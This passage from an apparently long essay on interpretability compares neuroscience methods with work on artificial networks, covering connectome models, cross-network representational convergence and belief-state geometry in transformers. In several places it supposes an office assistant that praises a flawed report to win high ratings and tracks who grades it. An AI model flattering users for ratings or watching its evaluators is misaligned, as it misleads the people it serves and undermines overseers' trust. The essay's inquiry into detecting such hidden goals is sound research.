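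In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, György Buzsáki, who records from groups of neurons, criticizes neuroscientists for taking terms inherited from philosophy, assuming they name real things, and searching the brain for matching activity. He would rather start with the brain and build a new vocabulary from its mechanisms, which is very close to the natural-science approach to artificial neural networks. A reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, rejects the priority he gives to the brain's physical machinery. The disagreement continues in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026), a paper on the physical traces of memory, which says that gathering data typically comes at the expense of theory and mentions proposals to suspend experiments until theory catches up.

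Behaviour-first research has an advantage with animals that it lacks with AI systems, because the researcher often has some idea of the animal's goals. Krakauer told the interviewer Jim Rutt that by behaviour he means, roughly, the actions an animal takes to pursue its goals successfully. A biologist can often guess those goals, since an animal has to eat and avoid being eaten. An investigator of the office assistant can't start from its goal, because that is what she is trying to find. Careful study of its behaviour would narrow the possibilities but might not settle whether it wants to help or wants high ratings.

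### Single neurons or whole populations

The parts-first camp is divided over which parts matter. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains thought through particular neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who showed how a whole network can store a memory, explains thought through the combined activity of many neurons. That activity can be pictured as a point moving through a space with one axis for each neuron. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 CCN conference session, brought together researchers from both sides, including Krakauer and David Barack.

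Experiments in which monkeys judge the direction of moving dots show how the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views differ. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one brain area respond to motion and pass signals to neurons in another, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in the second area do not add up evidence individually, and researchers can see the running total only when they combine the neurons' activity. A Hopfieldian treats that combined activity as the main explanation and uses the wiring to explain how it arises.

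Barack and Krakauer prefer the Hopfieldian view for explaining thought, though they accept that the Sherringtonian view works well for reflexes. They also set a high standard for calling something a representation: it must be about something, it must be able to be right or wrong, the system must use it to produce behaviour, and it must be able to occur without its usual cause. Activity that appears whenever a monkey sees a picture of an aeroplane might only be a response to the picture, but the same activity while the monkey was thinking of an absent aeroplane would be better evidence of a representation. This standard suits the search for goals, since a goal usually concerns something that has not happened yet.

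Interpretability has a similar division. Circuit research traces weighted connections between features, much as Sherrington's successors trace connections between neurons. Representation engineering locates and edits the directions that stand for concepts, and He et al. say it was inspired by the Hopfieldian view. Studying populations instead of single neurons doesn't settle which directions have meaning, a problem that sparse autoencoders also ran into.

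### What wiring diagrams have predicted

In 1986 neuroscientists published a wiring diagram for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 2017 Krakauer and colleagues called the understanding of how this wiring produces behaviour "frustratingly incomplete". *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. It reports progress on movement, and describes experiments in which inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupted the coordination of activity across the brain.

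Part of the difficulty is that wiring diagrams leave out whether a connection excites or inhibits and how strong it is, according to *Connectomes*, a 2026 review. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C. If both excite it with strength 1, and C needs a total of 2 to fire, C fires only when A and B are both active. If B inhibits it with strength −1, and C needs a total of 1, C fires when A is active and B is not. The same wiring can therefore perform different computations. Researchers who study artificial networks already have the sign and size of every weight, so work on the worm is a poor guide to their prospects.

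In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in the missing information by assuming a task. They built a model of part of the fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections copied from wiring data. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. Then they trained the model to estimate motion in short videos, because researchers had long known that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. They used no recordings of neural activity to build the model.

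The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction across those ten was right for all 32 cell types that experiments had shown to respond more to brightening or to darkening. The models also predicted that the neurons called T4 detect moving bright edges and that those called T5 detect moving dark ones.

The model suggests how a T4 cell can respond selectively to upward motion. The cell gets fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and delayed inhibition from just above. Suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to move between the two spots, and the inhibition takes 50 milliseconds to act. An edge moving up excites the cell at once, and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later, too late to prevent a response. An edge moving down reaches the upper spot first, so the inhibition and the excitation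 arrive together and cancel. Experiments on real flies had found a similar arrangement.

Both the wiring and the task were necessary. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers got brightening and darkening right but did poorly on direction. Trained models given only which types of cell connect to each other made poor predictions. A defender of the theory-first view can fairly point out that the task is a description at Marr's computational level. But that description specified only that the circuit estimates motion, and training determined the rest.

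The same study also shows why a task description is not enough. The 50 models had the same wiring and the same task, but they split into three groups that differed in how one type of T4 cell responded to motion. The cell preferred upward motion in one group, which is correct, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so they performed almost equally well. One measurement from a real fly was enough to pick the right group, and it also corrected the predictions for two other cell types.

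In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They hid the strengths of the connections and trained copies with the same wiring on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. A densely connected network can evidently do the same task in many different ways, so a researcher who knows the task can infer fairly little about what each part does without looking inside.

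Other researchers have tried to infer function from wiring more directly. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted that six fly cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and left the prediction for others to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) reports that wiring analyses have rediscovered well-studied circuits in worms and flies, but that it is unclear whether these circuits perform separate computations.

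The 2025 result most relevant to goals comes from a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* finds that the cells that drive muscles and organs are influenced mostly by sensory cells in the same part of the body. Longer circuits link these local loops, and brain regions for learning and navigation supervise the links. The researchers obtained this general account of how an animal controls itself largely by reading wiring. They compare it to distributed control in engineering, a pattern they recognised partly because engineers had already described it. The wiring shows which cells can influence which, but not what the fly is trying to do.

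These results somewhat strengthen the case for studying neural networks by observation first. In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that a wiring diagram could be used to predict what individual neurons do. Researchers can now do this for part of the fly's visual system, given a rough idea of the task. The case for finding a goal in a wiring diagram is much weaker, because researchers supplied the task in the best example.

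### When theory came first and when it did not

Researchers found some circuits after a theorist had described them. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how an animal could locate a sound from the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In his model, nerve fibres delay the signal from each ear by different amounts, and each cell in a row fires only when both signals reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the cell whose left fibre delays the signal 100 microseconds longer than its right fibre will fire. That cell's position in the row indicates the sound's direction.

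Experimenters later found most of this arrangement in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any amount of recording and staining would have produced such a rich explanation without Jeffress's idea. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so a researcher who trusted the theory without checking would have been wrong about them.

Research on how the brain tracks direction has a more complicated history. In the 1980s researchers recording from rats found cells that each fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. In the 1990s theorists proposed that such cells form a *ring attractor*. In a simple version, eight neurons sit in a circle, one for each of eight directions, and each excites its neighbours and inhibits the neurons on the far side. The activity settles into a single bump, which stays in place without further input and so stores the heading.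 Signals from the animal's turning move the bump round the circle.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from walking fruit flies and saw a bump of activity move around a ring-shaped part of the brain as the fly turned. The bump tracked the fly's heading even in the dark. The theory required only that the cells' connections form a ring, but in the fly the cells themselves are also arranged in one. This was a success for theory, although the theorists had set out to explain cells that others had already found by recording.

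In 2005 a group in Norway led by Edvard and May-Britt Moser discovered grid cells by recording from neurons in rats. Each grid cell fires at many places on the floor, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. The researchers were not testing a theory that predicted the pattern. Theorists have since tried to explain why a brain that tracks its own position would develop it.

The Mosers' group found grid cells using tuning, the method that misled Jonas and Kording on the chip. It worked on rats because the researchers compared firing with the animal's position, which was the right variable. They had reason to try position because in the 1970s others had found cells tuned to single places. On the chip, pixel brightness was the wrong variable, but nothing in the tuning curves showed this. The history of grid cells suggests that an observer needs a good guess about what to compare the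 activity with, and that earlier observations can supply one.

### Better access to networks than to brains

Interpretability researchers can do things neuroscientists can't. Lappalainen and colleagues note that neuroscientists can record activity only in limited situations, and must choose between recording a few neurons and recording more neurons with less precise timing. Neurons are also noisy, and an animal learns and tires, so no experiment on a brain repeats exactly.

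| | Living brain | Simulated chip | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Usually a sample of cells | Every transistor | Every activation |
| Repeating a run | Never exactly | Exactly | Exactly |
| Changing one part | Some single cells, in simple animals | Any transistor | Any weight or activation |
| Choosing the input | Possible, but hard to isolate one ability | Three games, without a player | Any input |
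| Checking the answer | No known answer | Known design | Usually no known answer |

Researchers have better access to an artificial neural network than to a brain, which removes some of the obstacles that neuroscientists blame for slow progress, such as missing connection strengths and short recordings. A researcher who suspects that a component is a "Donkey Kong transistor" can run the network on thousands of other inputs and see what else the component does. She can also replace one activation and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely possible in an animal. But a language model is vastly larger than the chip, which offsets some of this advantage.

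The chip experiment shows that access alone is not enough, since Jonas and Kording could also record and alter everything. They would have misinterpreted their results, mistaking a shared part for a specialised one or a by-product for a signal, if they had not already known the chip's design. The same errors are just as possible in a neural network, where researchers have no known design to check against.

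Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, argue that understanding how brains process information requires building models that can perform the same tasks. AI companies have built models that can write and converse, but still need interpretability to explain them, so building such a model can't be sufficient for understanding. Jonas and Kording recommend that researchers first try their methods on a complicated system whose workings they already know. This advice suits neural networks at least as well as brains, because someone who can record every activation may still be unable to tell whether her explanation is right.

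## Whether separately trained networks form the same concepts

Interpretability researchers seldom have a known design to check their explanations against, but they can check them against other networks. If networks trained by different teams with different data and methods all form the same concept, the concept is probably not an accident of one training run. Observers could then collect concepts from a few networks and expect to find them in the next one, without a theory of concepts. Olah and his co-authors hoped for this in 2020 when they proposed universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks form the same concepts, on evidence they called anecdotal.

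Theorists also expect convergence. If some summaries of the world are useful to any learner, as temperature is to anyone who studies a gas, then separately trained networks should learn them. *Natural abstractions*, a short summary of research on this idea by Wentworth and others, lists the best-known paper on convergence as an output of that research, although four machine-learning researchers at MIT wrote it. Both sides can cite agreement between networks as support, so it can't settle the dispute, but a clear lack of agreement would be awkward for both.

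### Scoring the agreement between two networks

Two networks' activations can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because their layers may differ in size, with 768 neurons in one and 4,096 in the other, and neuron 5 in one has no reason to match neuron 5 in the other. Researchers instead compare how the networks arrange a set of inputs. A network's activations for one input form a list of numbers, called its *representation* or *embedding* of that input, which marks a point in space. Two networks may place a dog at quite different points, but both may still place it nearer to a wolf than to a bus.

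The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* measures this kind of agreement. For each of n inputs, a researcher lists the k nearest other inputs in network A and the k nearest in network B, and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the average of this count divided by k:

S = (1/n) × Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Suppose a vision model processes photographs of five things and a language model processes their captions. To keep the arithmetic easy, each model represents a thing with a single number, and k is 2.

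| | Vision model | Language model | Two nearest (vision) | Two nearest (language) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 4 | wolf, cat | cat, car | ½ |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | 8 | 9 | car, cat | car, dog | ½ |
| Car | 9 | 7 | bus, cat | bus, dog | ½ |

The score is 3.5/5 = 0.7, which is less impressive than it looks because two neighbours picked at random from the four other things would match half the time on average. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1). The bus also has an animal among its neighbours in both models only because the set contains just one other vehicle.

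Other measures use the distances between all the inputs, not just the nearest neighbours. The best known is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which equals 1 when two networks arrange all the inputs identically apart from rotation and overall scale. If one network stretched long distances more than short ones, each input would keep the same nearest neighbours, but CKA could fall.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

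Li and colleagues proposed ways to align neurons across separately trained networks in 2016, and Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta Neurons" in 2023, which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the much broader proposal that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and larger networks are supposed to recover more of the reality that casts them.

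Their first test compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were also more similar to one another. The sample was lopsided because 49 of the models shared one small design and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic.

The second test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which means that on average the two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours. Chance for a single pair of layers is about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

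Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. If there is one best representation, a larger network is more likely to reach it. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and they think this tendency strengthens with network size.

They also give a mathematical argument, for an idealised world made of separate events. It uses *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

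PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If rain occurs in 20% of scenes, umbrellas in 10% and both together in 8%, they occur together 0.08/0.02 = 4 times as often as they would if they were independent, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, such a network gives each pair a similarity equal to its PMI plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one photograph and one caption, photographs occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

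Huh and colleagues measured how often colours appear near each other in a set of photographs, and separately took the embeddings of 20 colour words from language models. Both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. Colour is a convenient case, though, and the assumption that each event has one matching caption fails for most things. A photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and a caption can't describe everything a person sees in an eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how closely representations learned from images and from text can agree.

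### Correcting the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the reported agreement between networks came from their size. With 1,024 inputs and several thousand activations for each, some patterns line up by accident, and the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly with the width of the layer divided by the number of inputs. Depth also raises scores, because researchers don't know beforehand which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 40-layer one gives 480 chances for an accidental match. More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if they had nothing in common.

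Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that photographs and captions no longer belonged together, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below τ counts as zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation with the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance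 and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap, and adds that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

The surviving neighbour score is also weak, because an input's nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures may not be very near, as the bus in the example shows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might pick one in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well under the same test.

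The score stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, so that the two grew together. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so this shows agreement only on broad categories. On another set of photographs, lengthening the captions improved the agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but extending them to as many as 500 words didn't help further, and the gap remained. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models, and those that did better on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed better with vision models.

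Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of this disagreement to the measures, since two networks can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. They attribute the fall in the large collections at least partly to the shrinking neighbourhood, and Koepke and colleagues give a similar explanation. The remaining difference is whether agreement on broad categories should be called convergence.

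Shi and colleagues also question the correction for size. If a small model scores 0.30 with a chance threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, the raw score rises with size but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Whether that correction is fair depends on the threshold, and the best shuffled score may come from different layers than the real match. In one family of language models, calibrating the best score over all layers turned a correlation with size of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that convergence on distances remains an open question, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far.

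Agreement between networks on broad categories isn't much use to the investigator of the office assistant. She wants to separate answers meant to help from answers meant to please, and both would fall in the same category.

### Translating between networks and matching their features

The best evidence for fine-grained agreement comes from networks that process the same kind of input. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator between models that turn a passage of text into an embedding. They trained it on embeddings of different passages from the two models, so it never saw the same passage in both and had only the pattern of relationships among embeddings to go on. They trained it so that a passage translated into the other model's space and back ends up where it started, similar passages stay similar, and a second network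 can't tell translated embeddings from real ones.

They then translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates came from the same passage. On the kind of text used in training, this worked between 82% and 100% of the time. Three of the five models share a base model called BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so success on those pairs is weak evidence. Pairs with different base models also did well. On medical records, the translator found the right record 60% of the time for one pair with different base models and 1% for another. Even 1% is far above chance, but the lower accuracy suggests that the shared pattern holds less well, or is harder to find, in unfamiliar text.

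However, an embedding is a single point, while a concept is closer to a direction or a feature. Features are harder to match across models because, as the tests with different random seeds showed, even two sparse autoencoders trained on one network produce rather different dictionaries. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether the dictionaries are still arranged alike, just as a right triangle keeps its shape whether its corners are labeled A, B and C or Z, X and Y. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was active on the same words, then compared the two arrangements.

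In their best-known comparison, between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the middle layers scored 0.70 on a measure of how well the main directions line up, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. On a measure based on the distances between features, the score was only 0.195, though still well above chance. They typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and the two features in each kept pair had to share at least one of the words that activated them most, so the high score describes a minority of features already selected for matching. The models in each comparison also divided text into words and word fragments in the same way.

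Another method trains one dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, to describe two models at once and counts how many of its entries, or features, serve both. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies a crosscoder to two models trained from scratch: a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its parts, and a dense model, which uses all of them. It found 18,940 shared features, 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model, and a larger number specific to the dense model. The count of shared features is probably too high, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error twice, so training favours shared features, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains.

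### Whether shared data explains the agreement

Most large models learn from the same internet. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping data to produce agreement on broad categories. Data can overlap even when the files differ, because people choose what to photograph and write about, so a vision model and a language model both learn from what people find worth recording. Their agreement could reflect human attention as much as the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do.

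Some evidence suggests that similar training data isn't the only reason networks form similar concepts. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned map between them. The combined network still worked, although one half had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. But early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, and concepts such as "dog" belong to the later ones. Both sets of pictures were also photographs taken by people, so a stronger test would compare networks whose data had nothing to do with human choices. Huh and colleagues say that robotics, where data is scarcer, has not yet shown the same convergence.

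Whether networks share concepts because they were trained on similar data matters less to the observers than to the theorists. An observer can use shared concepts to interpret the next chatbot, whatever the reason they are shared, as long as companies keep training chatbots on similar text. Natural abstraction is a claim about the world, so to support it, networks must form the same concepts even when they are trained on substantially different data.

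Philosophers also raise the disjunction problem. Suppose a part of a network is active for every dog and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes make a mistake, or it might correctly represent the category "dog or fox at dusk". Finding a second network that behaves the same way doesn't settle which is true. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better account of what fixes a representation's content, the Platonic hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake accidental correlations for real representation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data line up, but rejects the idea that they are approaching an external truth. Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

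### Concepts that people lack and concepts that only people have

Separately trained networks may share concepts that people don't have. Koepke and colleagues found that vision models order the pictures within a category in much the same way as one another, but language models reading long captions do not reproduce that order. Vision models therefore share distinctions that the captions don't convey to language models. People may already recognize many of these distinctions, such as the pose of a car, but the scores don't guarantee it. Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction, a concept that would suit any learner, yet people had no precise concept of it for most of their history. A network could therefore find other such concepts before people do.

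The opposite worry is that some concepts depend on having a human mind. What counts as funny depends on what makes people laugh, and love depends on how people form attachments, so an AI that does neither might have no use for either concept. Koepke and colleagues draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of temperature differences, for example, and a bat's world consists of echoes. They also cite Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it.

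This worry applies less to language models, because they have to predict what people write. A model that can't detect when a character is joking will predict the next line badly. The feature comparisons fit this explanation. In two small language models from one family, the 24 matched features for emotions scored 0.83 on the same measure of alignment, against 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. In two Gemma models, the emotion features scored 0.60, against 0.12 for shuffled pairs.

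The reply has limits. To predict text, a network needs only a concept of what people find funny, which an anthropologist could have without being amused herself. The pressure to form the concept also comes from human text, so it would be weaker in a system that learned mainly from other sources, such as simulated physics or its own trial and error. If "natural" means useful to any learner in any surroundings, humour probably isn't natural, though it may be natural enough for a learner whose surroundings consist largely of people.

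### Shared concepts and different goals

We can learn little about networks' goals from the fact that they share concepts. A nurse and a poisoner may have exactly the same concept of a lethal dose but want different things. In decision-theoretic terms, this section is about the concepts behind an agent's probabilities, P, whereas its goal is its value function, U.

Two office assistants can make identical predictions about a flawed report and still act differently. Suppose both expect that pointing out the flaw will lead to a sound report with probability 0.9 and a high rating with probability 0.4. They expect that praising the draft will lead to a sound report with probability 0.2 and a high rating with probability 0.8. An assistant that values only sound reports will point out the flaw, because 0.9 is higher than 0.2. One that values only ratings will praise the draft, because 0.8 is higher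 than 0.4. Both have the same concepts of reports, flaws and ratings, so even a perfect neighbour score would not distinguish them.

The reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence don't apply to goals either. An accurate picture of the world helps with almost any goal, so very different systems might form the same picture, and that picture doesn't show which goal a system has. Two models might still acquire similar goals because their makers trained them in similar ways, but that would need separate evidence.

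Shared concepts could still help with the search. If "high rating" looks much the same in every model, an investigator who has learned to find it in one would know roughly where to start in the next. Wentworth's plan to aim an AI system at one of its own concepts would benefit too. A goal might also show up indirectly. The assistant that cares about ratings has a reason to track who is grading it, so it might make distinctions that the other assistant ignores. An investigator would then learn more from the features that two models don't share, which the standard crosscoder tends to undercount.

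## Theories that predicted a network's internal structure

Finding the same concept in several networks makes it more credible, but an observer still has to come across it first without knowing what to look for. The theory-first view gets better support when a theorist predicts what a network should contain and experimenters then find it, as happened with ring attractors in flies. The clearest case in artificial networks concerns how a network tracks something its inputs don't show directly.

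### Beliefs about a hidden source

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked what a network must track to predict a sequence as well as possible. They took their answer from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems.

Some sources of symbols are always in one of a few hidden states. At each step, the source emits a symbol and moves to its next state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the symbols has to infer the current state, even if she knows exactly how the source works. She needs a probability for each state and has to revise these probabilities after every symbol. This list of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

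One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Its hidden states are Z (about to emit 0), O (about to emit 1) and R (about to emit a random bit). Let bᵢ be the observer's probability that the source is in state i, and let Tᵢⱼ(x) be the probability that a source in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j. When she sees x, Bayes' rule gives her a new probability for each state j:

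b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / P(x)

P(x) is the probability she gave to x beforehand, which is the sum of the numerators for every j.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The source may have been in O, which always emits 1 and moves to R, and this contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to R. It may instead have been in R, which emits 1 half the time and moves to Z, and this contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to Z. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives her new probabilities of 1/3 for Z, 0 for O and 2/3 for R. If she then sees another 1, only R could have emitted it, so she knows the source is now in Z.

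| Bits seen | Z | O | R | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Chance that the bit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The observer makes the same prediction about the next bit after 1, 0 as after 0, 1, but different predictions about the bit after that. Shai and colleagues predicted that even a network trained only to predict the next symbol would keep track of this difference, because a network that discards it now will predict badly one step later.

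They also predicted the shape that the observer's belief states would form. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents complete uncertainty. With the source above, the observer's belief soon reaches a corner. Another source, called Mess3, also has three hidden states but emits the letters A, B and C in a way that keeps her uncertain. Each letter has its own update rule, which maps the triangle into part of itself. There can be 3 belief states after one letter, 9 after two and 27 after three, and as the sequences get longer the points form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale.

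The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from Mess3. It had four layers and used 64 activations to represent each position in a sequence. They then fitted a linear regression that estimates the three belief probabilities **b** from the activations **a**:

**b** ≈ W**a** + **c**

W and **c** are the fitted numbers. When the researchers plotted the estimates in the triangle, they saw the predicted fractal.

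A regression with 64 input variables might produce a good fit by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. When they fitted it to 20% of the network's inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the network tended to predict better when the fractal was more accurate. When they shuffled the belief states so that each input had the wrong one, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

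They also tried a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer of the trained network contained a good copy of them, but a regression on all the layers together recovered them, as one would expect if the network drops the distinctions between states with the same prediction at the end, where it only needs to predict the next bit. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-bit predictions accounted for 31%.

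An observer without the theory might have noticed something odd in these activations, but she would have had little reason to plot them in this triangle and no explanation for what she saw if she had. The result is good evidence that theory can help people decide where to look. It is stronger evidence than exists for natural latents, which still lack a comparable test on a trained network.

However, the theory implies only that the network must keep the information, not that a linear regression can read it. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. It took experiments to show that trained networks do represent them linearly. Shai and colleagues tested whether the network represents the belief states, but not whether it updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

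The larger question is whether these results hold beyond sources that the experimenters wrote themselves. Those sources had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Others have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different design, but with the same small sources. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind English text, so nobody can compute the belief states to compare with the activations. There would also be far more states than a model has activations at each position, so the model would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet specify how.

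Board games are an intermediate case. In Othello, the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so the belief state is the board. That may explain why researchers had already found the board inside a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. But this explanation came after the finding, and a board position is a more obvious thing to look for than a fractal.

Computational mechanics is a theory about the source of the data, which for a language model includes the people who wrote the text. A model that predicts these people well may represent what each of them wants, but the theory does not explain what the model itself is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything.

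### World models in capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve many different goals over several steps must have learned how its environment works. A network trained to predict needs some model of what it predicts, but it is less obvious that a network trained to act needs one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from interacting with it directly.

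The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The effects of actions may be random, but their probabilities don't change. A goal is a sequence of states to reach or actions to take in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

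The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible robot would repair a machine or fetch an engineer 80% of the time, this robot must succeed at least 60% of the time.

A *world model* here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. To extract it, Richens and colleagues offer the agent what amount to bets. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is to push ten times, and it must commit at the start to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. With r = 2, a perfect agent will choose "more than 2", which has a 62% chance. With r = 3, it will choose "at most 3", which has a 65% chance. Anyone who sees the agent's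 choice change between r = 2 and r = 3 can infer, without pushing the door, that it opens on between about 26% and 36% of pushes.

More pushes narrow the range, and a less competent agent widens it. The theorem limits the error in the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 101, and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. To reduce this limit to 0.01, the agent would have to be equally competent at goals of depth 10,001.

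Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partial observability and stochasticity, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a world model.

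An agent that cares only about the result of its next action is an exception. To open the door, it only needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can narrow down the probabilities at all from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

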